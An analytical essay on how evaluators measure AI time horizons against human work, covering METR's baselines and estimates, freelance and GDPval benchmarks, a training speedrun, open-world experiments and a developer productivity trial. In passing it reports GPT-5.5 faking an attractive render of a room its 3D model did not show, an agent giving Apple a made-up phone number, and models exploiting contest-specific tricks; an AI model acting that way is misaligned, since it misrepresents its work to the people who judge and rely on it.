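Some people think METR exaggerates how hard it is to make long tasks. One contributor, who was paid a couple of thousand dollars to build a task of about 20 hours, said that building it was fairly easy and took them less than 20 hours. Most of the effort went into meeting METR's required format and into recruiting and managing a playtester. The contributor doubted that making tasks could be what was holding METR back.

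By contrast, a METR researcher wrote in January that making tasks and timing people on them were "both super expensive". In its reply to the HCAST contributor, METR said it had spent more than $150,000 on baselines alone. The two may disagree partly because a contributor counts the hours spent on a task that worked, while an evaluator also pays for checking and repairing that task and for tasks that are thrown out. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and implement, and the experts behind FDE-Gym spent more than 100 hours per task.

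But the contributor is probably right about very long tasks. The human attempts at a TasteVal problem took roughly 200 hours (three experts at about 67 hours each), nearly seven times as long as building it. Even if an author finds a quick way to create a 160-hour task, someone still has to spend 160 hours attempting it.

### Higher pay and borrowed staff

Better pay should attract more people. An engineer on $200,000 a year earns about $17,000 a month before tax. METR's advertisement offers up to $250 an hour with bonuses, and at that rate a 160-hour task would pay $40,000. Many engineers would probably take a month's unpaid leave for that if their employers agreed. TasteVal, which paid more than twice METR's minimum, recruited researchers from some of the best-known organisations in the field.

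Paying experts a fee for each week of serious work, with a smaller bonus for the result, would probably keep more of them working on hard tasks than METR's bonuses do, although they would have less reason to hurry. No level of pay can quickly increase the number of people who understand a narrow research problem, and researchers at the leading AI companies often earn far more than $200,000.

Those companies could lend their own staff, since they already have experts, secure computers and permission to discuss confidential work. Anthropic did this on a small scale when two of its researchers spent a week on a problem that it later gave to nine copies of Claude. A company's own researchers are also the right people to compare a model with if the company wants to know whether the model could replace them.

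Results from company staff would not be directly comparable with METR's, because people who already know a project finish its tasks much faster than METR's contractors do. Company staff also have a stake in how capable their employer's model looks. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by choosing the tasks, assigning people to them at random and publishing every attempt, but the company would have to give up a month of each researcher's work.

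Judging work takes experts much less time than doing it. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's employees scored the results. Newsroom America reports that the employees considered none of the designs useful. Their judgment is informative because designing evaluations is their own job. But it doesn't show how long a person would take or how well a person would score, and without mixing in designs by people, METR can't tell how often its staff would reject a colleague's work.

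### Timing a few tasks or parts of tasks

An evaluator could time people on a few long tasks and use the results to check its estimates for the rest. METR found that the natural logarithm of its estimated times had a standard deviation of 1.05 around the true value. If it chose ten tasks at random and got three successes on each, for $240,000 at its minimum rate, it would know the average error in its estimates to within a factor of about 2, or about 2.7 with five tasks. With such a small sample, METR could detect that its estimates for long tasks were three times too high, but would probably miss an error of 50%.

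Checking METR's time estimates against measured times requires a random sample of tasks, and so far the sample hasn't been random. METR has no measured time for a task if it asked nobody to attempt it, nobody chose to, or nobody succeeded. The long tasks with baselines are therefore likely to be those that people found clearer or easier. METR's estimates could be accurate for these tasks and still be badly wrong for the others. To find out, METR would have to assign people to tasks they might prefer to avoid and pay them enough to continue.

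In theory, the cheapest remedy is to split long tasks among several people. An evaluator could divide 160 hours of work into 20 parts of about eight hours and give each to a different person, for the same total pay. Nobody would have to leave a job, and if one person dropped out, the evaluator would lose only a day's work. The estimate of the total time would also be more precise, because fast and slow people would balance each other out. If the parts varied independently, one successful completion of each would give the total time to within about 40%, compared with a factor of 4.6 if one person did everything.

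A long task, in METR's sense, can't be split cleanly among several people. METR once split a repair to its own software in two, but only because the description contained two unrelated jobs. In most long projects, the later steps depend on what went wrong earlier. Someone would have to do much of the project first to know where to divide it, and would make many of the hardest decisions along the way. Each new person would then need time to understand what the others had done. The total time could easily be several times what one person would take, or much less if the instructions for each part gave away too much of the solution.

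An evaluator could instead have people work on the project in turn, each leaving notes for the next. This would preserve more of the project's difficulty than writing 20 separate tasks in advance. But each person would start out new to the project, while the AI agent would keep its own memory of it from start to finish. To find out how much difference this makes, the evaluator would need at least a few people to do the whole project alone.

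## Estimating human time when nobody has been timed

Until someone pays people to attempt the longest tasks, evaluators have to guess how long those tasks would take a person. METR does this for about 66 (29%) of the 228 tasks in its January suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian. These include 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only about 40 of the 197 shorter ones.

### Where the estimates come from

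The task's author is the easiest person to ask for a time estimate, but they already know the solution and may guess too low because they forget how long it takes to find. They may also guess too high because they remember how much work it took to build the task. An independent expert has neither problem but has to imagine the whole project, and will guess too low if they leave out the wrong turns.

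When METR has no reliable baseline for a task, it sometimes uses the time a tester took in a quality check, a trial run to confirm that the task works. That time is measured rather than guessed, but the tester isn't trying to be fast and may stop to report faults or ask the task's author for help.

A language model can estimate human times for thousands of tasks in an afternoon for very little money. AI companies need that many estimates to sort their everyday work by length, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does with the company's internal research tasks.

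A job's price could also be used to estimate how long it takes, since it reflects what a client was willing to pay rather than someone's guess, but it's unclear how reliable this is. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and AI models' success rates. In METR's January notes, a researcher who had expected price to be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours still couldn't explain the result. Price may be a poor measure of hours, or the hours a job takes may not show how hard it is for AI.

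### Estimates compared with measured times

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested the task writers' time estimates by having other people do the work. Their benchmark has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals first spent five to ten days acting out a client project, which produced a realistic collection of emails, spreadsheets and reports. Experts then wrote tasks that use those files. In one of the simplest, the AI agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model and the annual accounts.

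The experts also estimated how long each task would take a professional, and their estimates averaged 1.82 hours. For 96 of the tasks, someone who had neither written nor reviewed the task then did it from scratch. The estimates for those 96 averaged 1.70 hours, and the work took 1.37 hours on average.

The paper gives the overestimate as 0.45 hours, or 33%, but its two averages differ by only 0.33 hours, or 24%. The mistake probably came from comparing the lower average, 1.37 hours, with the average estimate for all 480 tasks, 1.82 hours, which produces the printed figures.

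An overestimate of 24% is small. If all of METR's times were too long by that much, its horizons would be overstated by about six weeks of AI progress, at the 131-day doubling time. However, errors on individual tasks can cancel in an average. If an expert guesses four hours for a two-hour task and two hours for a four-hour task, the average is exactly right even though both estimates are off by a factor of two. The experts in APEX-Agents were also estimating an hour or two of familiar work, in fields where they had nearly 13 years of experience on average, whereas few people have watched even one colleague spend a month alone on a self-contained task.

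The attempts also exposed minor problems in 10% of the tasks, such as faults in the instructions or scoring rules, and Vidgen and colleagues then corrected similar problems in the rest of the benchmark. Estimating a task's time can't reveal such faults, because the estimator never reaches the step where the task breaks.

Since 80% of METR's own estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, about 95% should be within a factor of eight. If errors are as large for longer tasks, a task that an expert estimates at 40 hours could take anywhere from 5 hours to nearly eight working weeks. Timing a single successful attempt narrows the margin to a factor of 4.6, which is about as informative as two expert estimates with independent errors. Experts' errors often won't be independent, because experts in the same field tend to imagine the same solution and overlook the same difficulties.

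### Times estimated by language models

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one, a program has to learn to identify which of five shapes is hidden in a scatter of 512 points. The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to time people and asked language models for estimates instead. Four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) estimated how long a typical AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach each of five scores between 25% and 95%. The models received a full description of the task and the researcher's working conditions, along with examples of programs that had reached various scores. Their estimates for the same task still sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

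The creator had written down personal estimates for three of the tasks before seeing the models' answers. The creator's estimates were about a third of the models' for the lowest score and an eighth for the highest. The creator thinks this is because someone with weeks to spend will find shortcuts, such as labelling the data by hand or working out how it was generated, which estimates based on examples of conventional code would miss.

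Based on the language models' time estimates, the best AI models' horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8). When the creator rescaled the times to match the personal estimates, the horizons became three to eight times shorter, but the doubling time rose only to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8). The rescaled horizons were close to METR's, which the creator thinks is probably a coincidence.

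Another check weakly supported the language models' estimates. Ideally, GPT-5's horizon would be the same whether the creator calculated it from low scores or high ones, but it was shorter for high scores, and rescaling widened the gap. The support is weak because a high score may depend on a clever idea that takes a person little time but that AI rarely has. Nobody has timed a person on any of these tasks, so there is no way to tell which set of times is more accurate.

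### Random errors and errors that grow with length

WeirdML's trend held despite a disagreement that changed its time horizons severalfold. Random errors affect a trend even less. Suppose half the recorded times in a suite are twice as long as they should be, the other half are half as long, and both errors occur at every task length. An AI model's success rate will then fall less sharply as recorded time increases, but it will still cross 50% at roughly the same point. Any remaining error will be small compared with the roughly 14 doublings in time horizon between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

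The danger is an error that grows with the length of the task. In WeirdML, the two sets of times disagreed by a factor of three at low scores and eight at high ones, which changed the doubling time by almost a fifth. In January, METR reported a similar worry from Tom Cunningham, that its estimates for long tasks are consistently too long or too short. Such an error would appear only once AI models became good enough for those tasks to affect their horizons. The trend would then bend as if the pace of AI progress had changed.

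In an invented example, the true horizon doubles every four months. People have been timed on tasks of up to eight hours, and the times for longer tasks are estimated. Beyond eight hours, each doubling of a task's true length adds one and a half doublings to its estimate in one version of the example, and half a doubling in the other.

| Month | True horizon | Horizon if estimates grow too fast | Horizon if estimates grow too slowly |
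|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 8 | 16 hours | 23 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 | 32 hours | 64 hours | 16 hours |
| 16 | 64 hours | 181 hours | 23 hours |

After month 4, the apparent doubling time is the true one divided by 1.5 in the first version and by 0.5 in the second. Progress seems to speed up to a doubling every 2.7 months in the first and slow down to one every eight months in the second, even though nothing about the AI models has changed. Estimates that grow too slowly can also hide a real acceleration. If true horizons had started doubling every two months, the chart would still have shown a doubling every four months.

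METR's results for 2025 allow a rough test of whether overlong time estimates explain the apparent acceleration in AI progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 113 days, compared with an average of 196 days since 2019. If overlong estimates had made the horizon for Opus 4.5 50% too long, the true doubling time would be about 150 days, still faster than the average. The measured horizon would have to be twice the true one for the acceleration to disappear. That is unlikely, since METR found that counting every task of more than eight hours as eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%. Progress therefore probably sped up in 2025, but by an uncertain amount.

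METR points out that in a model by the AI Futures group, changing one setting, how quickly the growth of time horizons speeds up, moves the predicted date of the first AI system that can fully automate programming between 2028 and 2050.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR's longest tasks had a limited influence on the horizons of 2025, but they matter much more now. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements of how well public AI models do work relevant to AI research, using the much longer tasks that METR had added and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

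At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year. A model with a horizon of 167 hours, METR's working month, would arrive about seven months after one with a horizon of 40 hours. If all the new estimates are twice as long as they should be, the 167-hour model would arrive another three and a half months later.

The pace is also uncertain. METR's earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months, and the change to 3.6 months could reflect either a further acceleration or an error in the time estimates that grows slightly with task length. If the estimates rise by 8% too much with each doubling of a task's true length, a real doubling time of four months will appear as 3.6.

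Much of the coverage gave the impression that METR had timed people doing a week's work and then seen AI do the same. Newsroom America wrote that METR rated each task by how long human testers took to finish it. That was already wrong for most of the long tasks in January, and the same article describes the added tasks' times as estimates. The title of METR's post more cautiously adds that the models' capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

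The open-ended tasks involve judgement, and a program can't score them. METR's employees found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but the models are improving at this. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar, but both accounts are second-hand, and a borderline rating could easily be reported as a pass or a fail. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. For this kind of comparison, METR needs to know how well people do the work but not how long it takes.

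Models probably lag on such work partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training program rewards the successful ones. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Matt Putz, one of the post's authors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

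Estimated times are also less meaningful for these tasks. A programming task ends when the program passes its tests, so an expert can at least picture the end point. Someone designing an evaluation could stop after a day or keep improving it for a month, so the estimate depends on how good the result has to be. The horizon of about a week is therefore best read as applying to work with a clear end point.

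### What estimates can support at a week or a month

Experts can easily tell an hour's work from a month's, but they are less reliable at telling a week's work from a month's. If their errors are independent and as large as METR found, there is about a one-in-six chance that a task estimated at 40 hours would take longer than one estimated at 167 hours.

A horizon based on dozens of tasks is more reliable than any single estimate, unless the estimates all share the same error. For GPT-6 Astra's true horizon to be one working day, the estimates would have to be about five times too long, which is far more than the 24% in APEX-Agents but within the range of disagreement in WeirdML. It is therefore fairly safe to say that AI models can now do well-defined tasks of more than a day, but estimates cannot show whether the true figure is two days or two weeks.

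Estimates also make it harder to tell whether human time still predicts how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's difficulty for AI against its human time, because METR's usual method would not reveal a new flat or steep stretch among longer tasks. But suppose the plot used estimated times and showed that week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-day ones. Human time might have stopped predicting difficulty, or the "week-long" tasks might really take people two days.

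Timing people on a few of these tasks would help to separate the two. Week-long tasks are a good place to start, because timing one costs a quarter as much as timing a month-long task. If METR chose ten at random and got one successful attempt at each, the work would take about 400 hours and cost $20,000 at its minimum rate. METR would then know the average error in its week-long estimates to within a factor of about 2.2. Getting three successes per task would make that figure only slightly more precise.

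To find out whether the error grows with task length, METR would also have to time people on shorter tasks that have estimates. Adding ten day-long tasks would cost only $4,000, but comparing the two groups would reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more. That would rule out the worst cases but would not distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of four months.

Unsuccessful attempts would also be informative. If a well-matched expert were still working after 80 hours on a task estimated at 40, the estimate would probably be too low. The screen recordings might be the most useful result. They would show whether people given a week find the shortcuts that WeirdML's creator expected, and METR's experts could use the recordings to revise their estimates for tasks that nobody has attempted.

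## Using work that people have already done

Evaluators can give an AI agent a task that a person has already done and use that person's result as the human baseline. For example, a freelancer may have spent 60 hours on a client's animation, or a programmer may have spent months of evenings on a public contest. The evaluator then doesn't have to pay for a week of expert work, recruit anyone, keep them motivated or wait for them to finish.

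Buying past work can be much cheaper than paying people to repeat it. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of freelancers' past work for an average of $41 each. The 240 projects in their final collection had taken people an average of 28.9 hours. Paying people to repeat those projects at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour would cost about $347,000, while all 550 samples the team gathered would have cost about $22,500 at $41 each.

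The people who did this work weren't planning for a comparison, so the evaluator has to find out afterwards how long it took and under what conditions, and usually can't find out who else tried and failed.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do whole projects of the kind that people sell on freelance websites. Each project consists of a client's brief, any files that came with it, and the work that the professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes several of them. In one, the client wants a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and realistic pictures. In another, a tree-care company supplies a voice recording and wants a one-minute animated advertisement to go with it. (The Center, a nonprofit, developed the index with the company Scale AI.)

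The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average cost was higher, at $633, because a few projects were very large, some taking over 100 hours. The professionals reported these figures themselves, and nobody timed the work.

Three human evaluators compare the AI agent's work on each project with the professional's. They judge whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Each judgement takes 11 minutes on average, so each new agent requires more than 130 hours of judging.

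In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were crude, such as delivering an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is 99 of the 240 projects, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise.

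Better test conditions probably explain some of the improvement. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, which improved the results. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged.

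The 41.3% is also hard to compare with a human score. The index includes only projects that a professional completed successfully, so the professionals score 100% by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse, though nobody has measured how often. Fable 5.2 is therefore closer to a typical freelancer on these projects than 41.3% suggests. But the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, where AI agents may do worse.

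Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Agreement would be high even by chance, because almost every project in the 2025 tests failed. Two evaluators who each picked 3% of the projects at random as successes would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure reflects agreement about what counts as a failure, which was easy to judge in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

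Automated judging doesn't work yet. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects done by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators had accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and AI judges, like AI workers, are bad at that.

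The Center found that the freelancers' hours don't predict whether models succeed, which makes them a poor basis for a time horizon. Models did as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. For example, they still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional does quickly, but they can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Errors in the reported hours are unlikely to be the main reason, since they would have to be enormous to hide a trend between one-hour and hundred-hour projects. Longer projects may still be harder within a single kind of work, but Fable 5 had only 38 successes across 23 categories, too few to show it.

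### GDPval and blind grading

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers 44 occupations, many of them office jobs such as lawyer and accountant. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks and supplied the finished product. They said the tasks take about seven hours on average and several weeks at most. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI model's product with the human one without knowing which was which.

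Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, know which work is the professional's. An evaluator who expects AI work to be poor may look harder for faults in it. Blind grading removes much of that bias, but not all of it, because an experienced evaluator may recognise a model's writing style.

In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. An AI model exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat more than 50%, because ties count. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would win half of the rest and score 55%. Whether AI matches professionals depends heavily on which of their work an evaluator collects. Models were close to the experts on GDPval in the same autumn that they failed at least 97% of freelance projects. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects need 3D models, video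 or sound.

OpenAI has since built a second version with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. The test is internal, so outsiders can't check who did the human work or how long it took.

### Kaggle competitions

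Public competitions offer far more human attempts per task than any evaluator could pay for. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. An AI agent gets 24 hours on each problem, and the evaluator looks up where its score would have placed on the old leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in large competitions and in the top 40% in those with fewer than 250 teams. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

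Kaggle competitions often last for months, but the leaderboards don't show how long anyone worked. A team in the top 10% may have spent a weekend or a thousand hours, so we can't use a medal to estimate how long the work took. The leaderboards also mix professionals with beginners who submitted one entry to see how the site works.

Contamination is a further problem, because winners often publish their methods and code, and AI models are trained on them. OpenAI rewrote the competition descriptions to disguise them and found that scores hardly changed, so the agents were probably not recalling specific solutions. But they may still have benefited more generally from training on hundreds of winning entries. In older competitions, agents can also use methods that didn't exist when the human entrants competed.

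### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) used another public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to compare people and AI agents by cost. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on the same eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 people set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

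METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same total improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do. METR separately considers the smaller budget at which one more dollar yields as much improvement from people as from the agent.

Suppose people speed up training by 1% for every $2,500, however much they spend. A hypothetical agent's total improvement grows with the square root of spending, so it gains 0.5% for $625 and 1% for $2,500. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500, where both have gained 1%. But beyond $625, each further dollar would buy more improvement from people, so a manager who knew this would spend $625 on the agent and the rest on people. The agent's 0.5% would have cost $1,250 in human labour, so using the agent saves $625, a quarter of its horizon. METR considers this saving a somewhat better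 guide to economic value but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

The horizon exists only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches soon strips them, and sending it back won't help. If agents stop falling behind at large budgets, the two curves never cross. This may already be true of some problems, since TasteVal's experts showed no sign of catching up as the budget grew.

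#### What a 1% speedup costs people

The contest's public record contains the code and the results but not the hours people spent on each record. METR interviewed two people who had set 25 of the records between them and asked about six in detail. They recalled spending 142 hours on these six, which together gave a speedup of 9.8%. That is about 14 hours for each 1%, though the rate ranged from about 4 hours for one record to 53 for another.

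METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the work involved. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, and scaling up by that factor gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The two methods agree well, but they aren't independent. The correction factor comes from the interviews, so both results depend on what two people remembered about six records.

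The model was poor at estimating how long individual records took. One contributor spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a small change, and the model estimated 7 hours. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which leave little trace in the code.

The true cost is probably higher than $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that, according to its interview notes, one contributor spent over a year thinking about the contest and discussing it with others. Spread over his 18 records, these would add about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. METR also left out the cost of computing, but this matters less because each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records.

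#### What the agents achieved

METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 and five days each, with 32 graphics processors. They started from record 78, set in March 2026, which takes about 86 seconds. METR had tried starting from a record of November 2024, but the models had already learned about later improvements. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one. No model showed any knowledge of the records after number 78. The drawback of the later start was that an AI system had helped to set at least one earlier record, and some of the improvements that agents find easily had probably already been made.

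Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster. METR reran the promising ones more than 40 times. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made it 4% faster.

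The contest's maintainer then reviewed these two models' changes. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's reorganised method of loading data. He rejected tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that target. The headline horizons include the gains from these tricks.

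The horizons also depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest price the ranking of the two models reverses. METR argues that any reasonable yardstick is still useful for comparing models, but the dollar figures deserve little weight. The speedup is more reliable because METR measured it directly.

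Even that applies only to this contest at this stage. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, mentions a similar experiment from March 2026, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's agents cut the training time of another small language model by 11% in two days. The most likely reason for the difference is that people had spent much less effort optimising his code. METR's results are also dated. The Decoder pointed out that the study did not include Fable 5 or Opus 5, which Anthropic had already released.

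### Very large single projects

Some evaluators give an AI agent one very large job and describe what happens. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000. The compiler could process Linux, one of the largest C programs in common use, and passed a large share of the standard tests.

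No person built a compiler under the same conditions, so the project has no human baseline. Existing compilers are a poor substitute, because people developed them over many years for far more demanding users. Their source code is also public, and Claude has probably learned from it. The project shows that an AI agent can keep making progress on a large, well-defined program and roughly what that costs, but not how many weeks the same work would take people. The compiler's usefulness is also in dispute, because users complained that it failed on a trivial example program when they followed the standard instructions.

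Kapoor and colleagues call such projects open-world evaluations and argue that they are worth running despite a sample of one. They usually involve one or a few long tasks in realistic settings. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, and the evaluators study the record of its work instead of calculating an average score.

The argument for them is that benchmarks can either overstate or understate what AI can do in practice. Developers can train on any task defined precisely enough to score automatically, so benchmark scores may exceed practical ability. But an agent may also fail a benchmark task because it is blocked by a website's check for human users, or because spending $20,000 on each of several hundred tasks is too expensive. To get early warning of what AI will soon do cheaply, people need to know the best an agent can achieve with generous help.

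In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent create a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, although it lost track of its login details and gave Apple a made-up phone number. Of the $1,000 total, building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest went on checking for ten days whether Apple had approved it. They warned Apple a month before publishing, because spammers could soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. A comparison with an average developer would add little to that warning.

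This matters a lot when asking whether AI can replace the developer. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one or two runs can't rank AI agents against each other, and the same applies to ranking them against people. When people step in to help, it is also unclear how much of the success is due to the agent.

The research group Epoch AI has turned one such experiment into a repeatable test. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to have AI do three of his own tasks, but it failed at all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended this to other regular work at Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models earned 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard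 for an employee. This standard is unusually relevant because it comes from people who do the work and would have to use the results, but it reflects only one small organisation.

### Missing failures and unequal conditions

Finished work comes from people who succeeded. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) points out that failed ideas don't appear in the speedrun's records. The interviews recovered some of that effort, but only from two of the most successful contributors. Someone who worked for 50 hours and never set a record does not appear at all. If such people together put in as many hours as METR counted, the human time needed for a 1% speedup would double. The freelance projects have the same gap, since jobs that clients rejected or freelancers abandoned never became samples.

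These missing failures make AI agents look weaker than they are, as do the failed attempts that METR leaves out of its human times. Contamination makes agents look stronger than they are. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so an evaluator can't assume that they cancel out.

The people and the AI agents also worked under different conditions. A freelancer could usually ask the client what a vague sentence meant, while the agent has only the brief. But Mazeika and colleagues cleaned up the briefs and asked freelancers for anything that was missing, so the agent starts with better instructions than many freelancers get. Speedrun volunteers often experimented on a single graphics processor, while the agents had 32, but the volunteers could spend months on an idea and discuss it with rivals.

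Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by approaching people before they start work. A contest organiser could ask everyone who registers to log their hours, including those who later give up, and a freelance website could do the same for a random sample of new jobs. People would still do the work for their own reasons, so the evaluator would pay only for the record-keeping. Evaluators would have to wait while people did the work, but the results would include the failures, and AI models could not have seen the solutions in training.

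## Randomised trials of developers working with and without AI

Researchers who measure uplift already recruit people who are about to start work they would do anyway. They measure how much faster people work when they may use AI, rather than whether an AI agent can do a task alone. They randomly choose which tasks or people get AI, so a consistent difference between the two groups should come from the AI and not from the choice of tasks or people.

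Developers in these trials are paid to work on their own projects during their usual hours, so researchers don't have to build artificial week-long tasks or persuade experts to leave their jobs to attempt them. The trials do, however, need developers who are willing to do part of their work without AI. Such developers were fairly easy to find in early 2025, but within a year recruiting them had become hard enough to undermine METR's main trial.

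### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code.

METR advertised for developers through its own networks, online forums and the public profiles of active contributors. It received 51 expressions of interest and kept about 20 people. Two later dropped out of the results because their projects had paused, and METR excluded another for widespread cheating. It paid $150 an hour, three times its minimum rate for baseliners. The developers worked about 490 hours in total, so their pay for this work came to roughly $74,000.

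Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as faults to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability. Of the 246 completed tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed the code.

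METR randomised access to AI for each task, so it could compare each developer's work with and without AI, and differences in skill between developers mattered little. Fixing the list of tasks in advance was just as important, because AI can make people look more productive by changing what they produce. Kwa (2026) later calculated that developers in this trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per completed task when they could use AI, so a researcher who measured output in lines of code would have reported a large gain.

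In fact, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

### Turning the coefficient into a percentage

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression on the logarithm of working time:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, which accounts for some tasks being much bigger than others. The remaining variation goes into ε. The coefficient β is the effect of AI on the logarithm of time, and the percentage change in time is:

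S = exp(β) − 1

A 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174, because exp(0.174) is 1.19. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The standard error of β was about 0.079, so its 95% interval runs from 0.174 − 1.96 × 0.079 to 0.174 + 1.96 × 0.079, or from 0.019 to 0.329. Converting both ends gives a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. (The percentages aren't symmetrical. A β of −0.174 would mean 16% less time, not 19%.)

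Adjusting for task size made a considerable difference. Comparing average times alone gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly bigger. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

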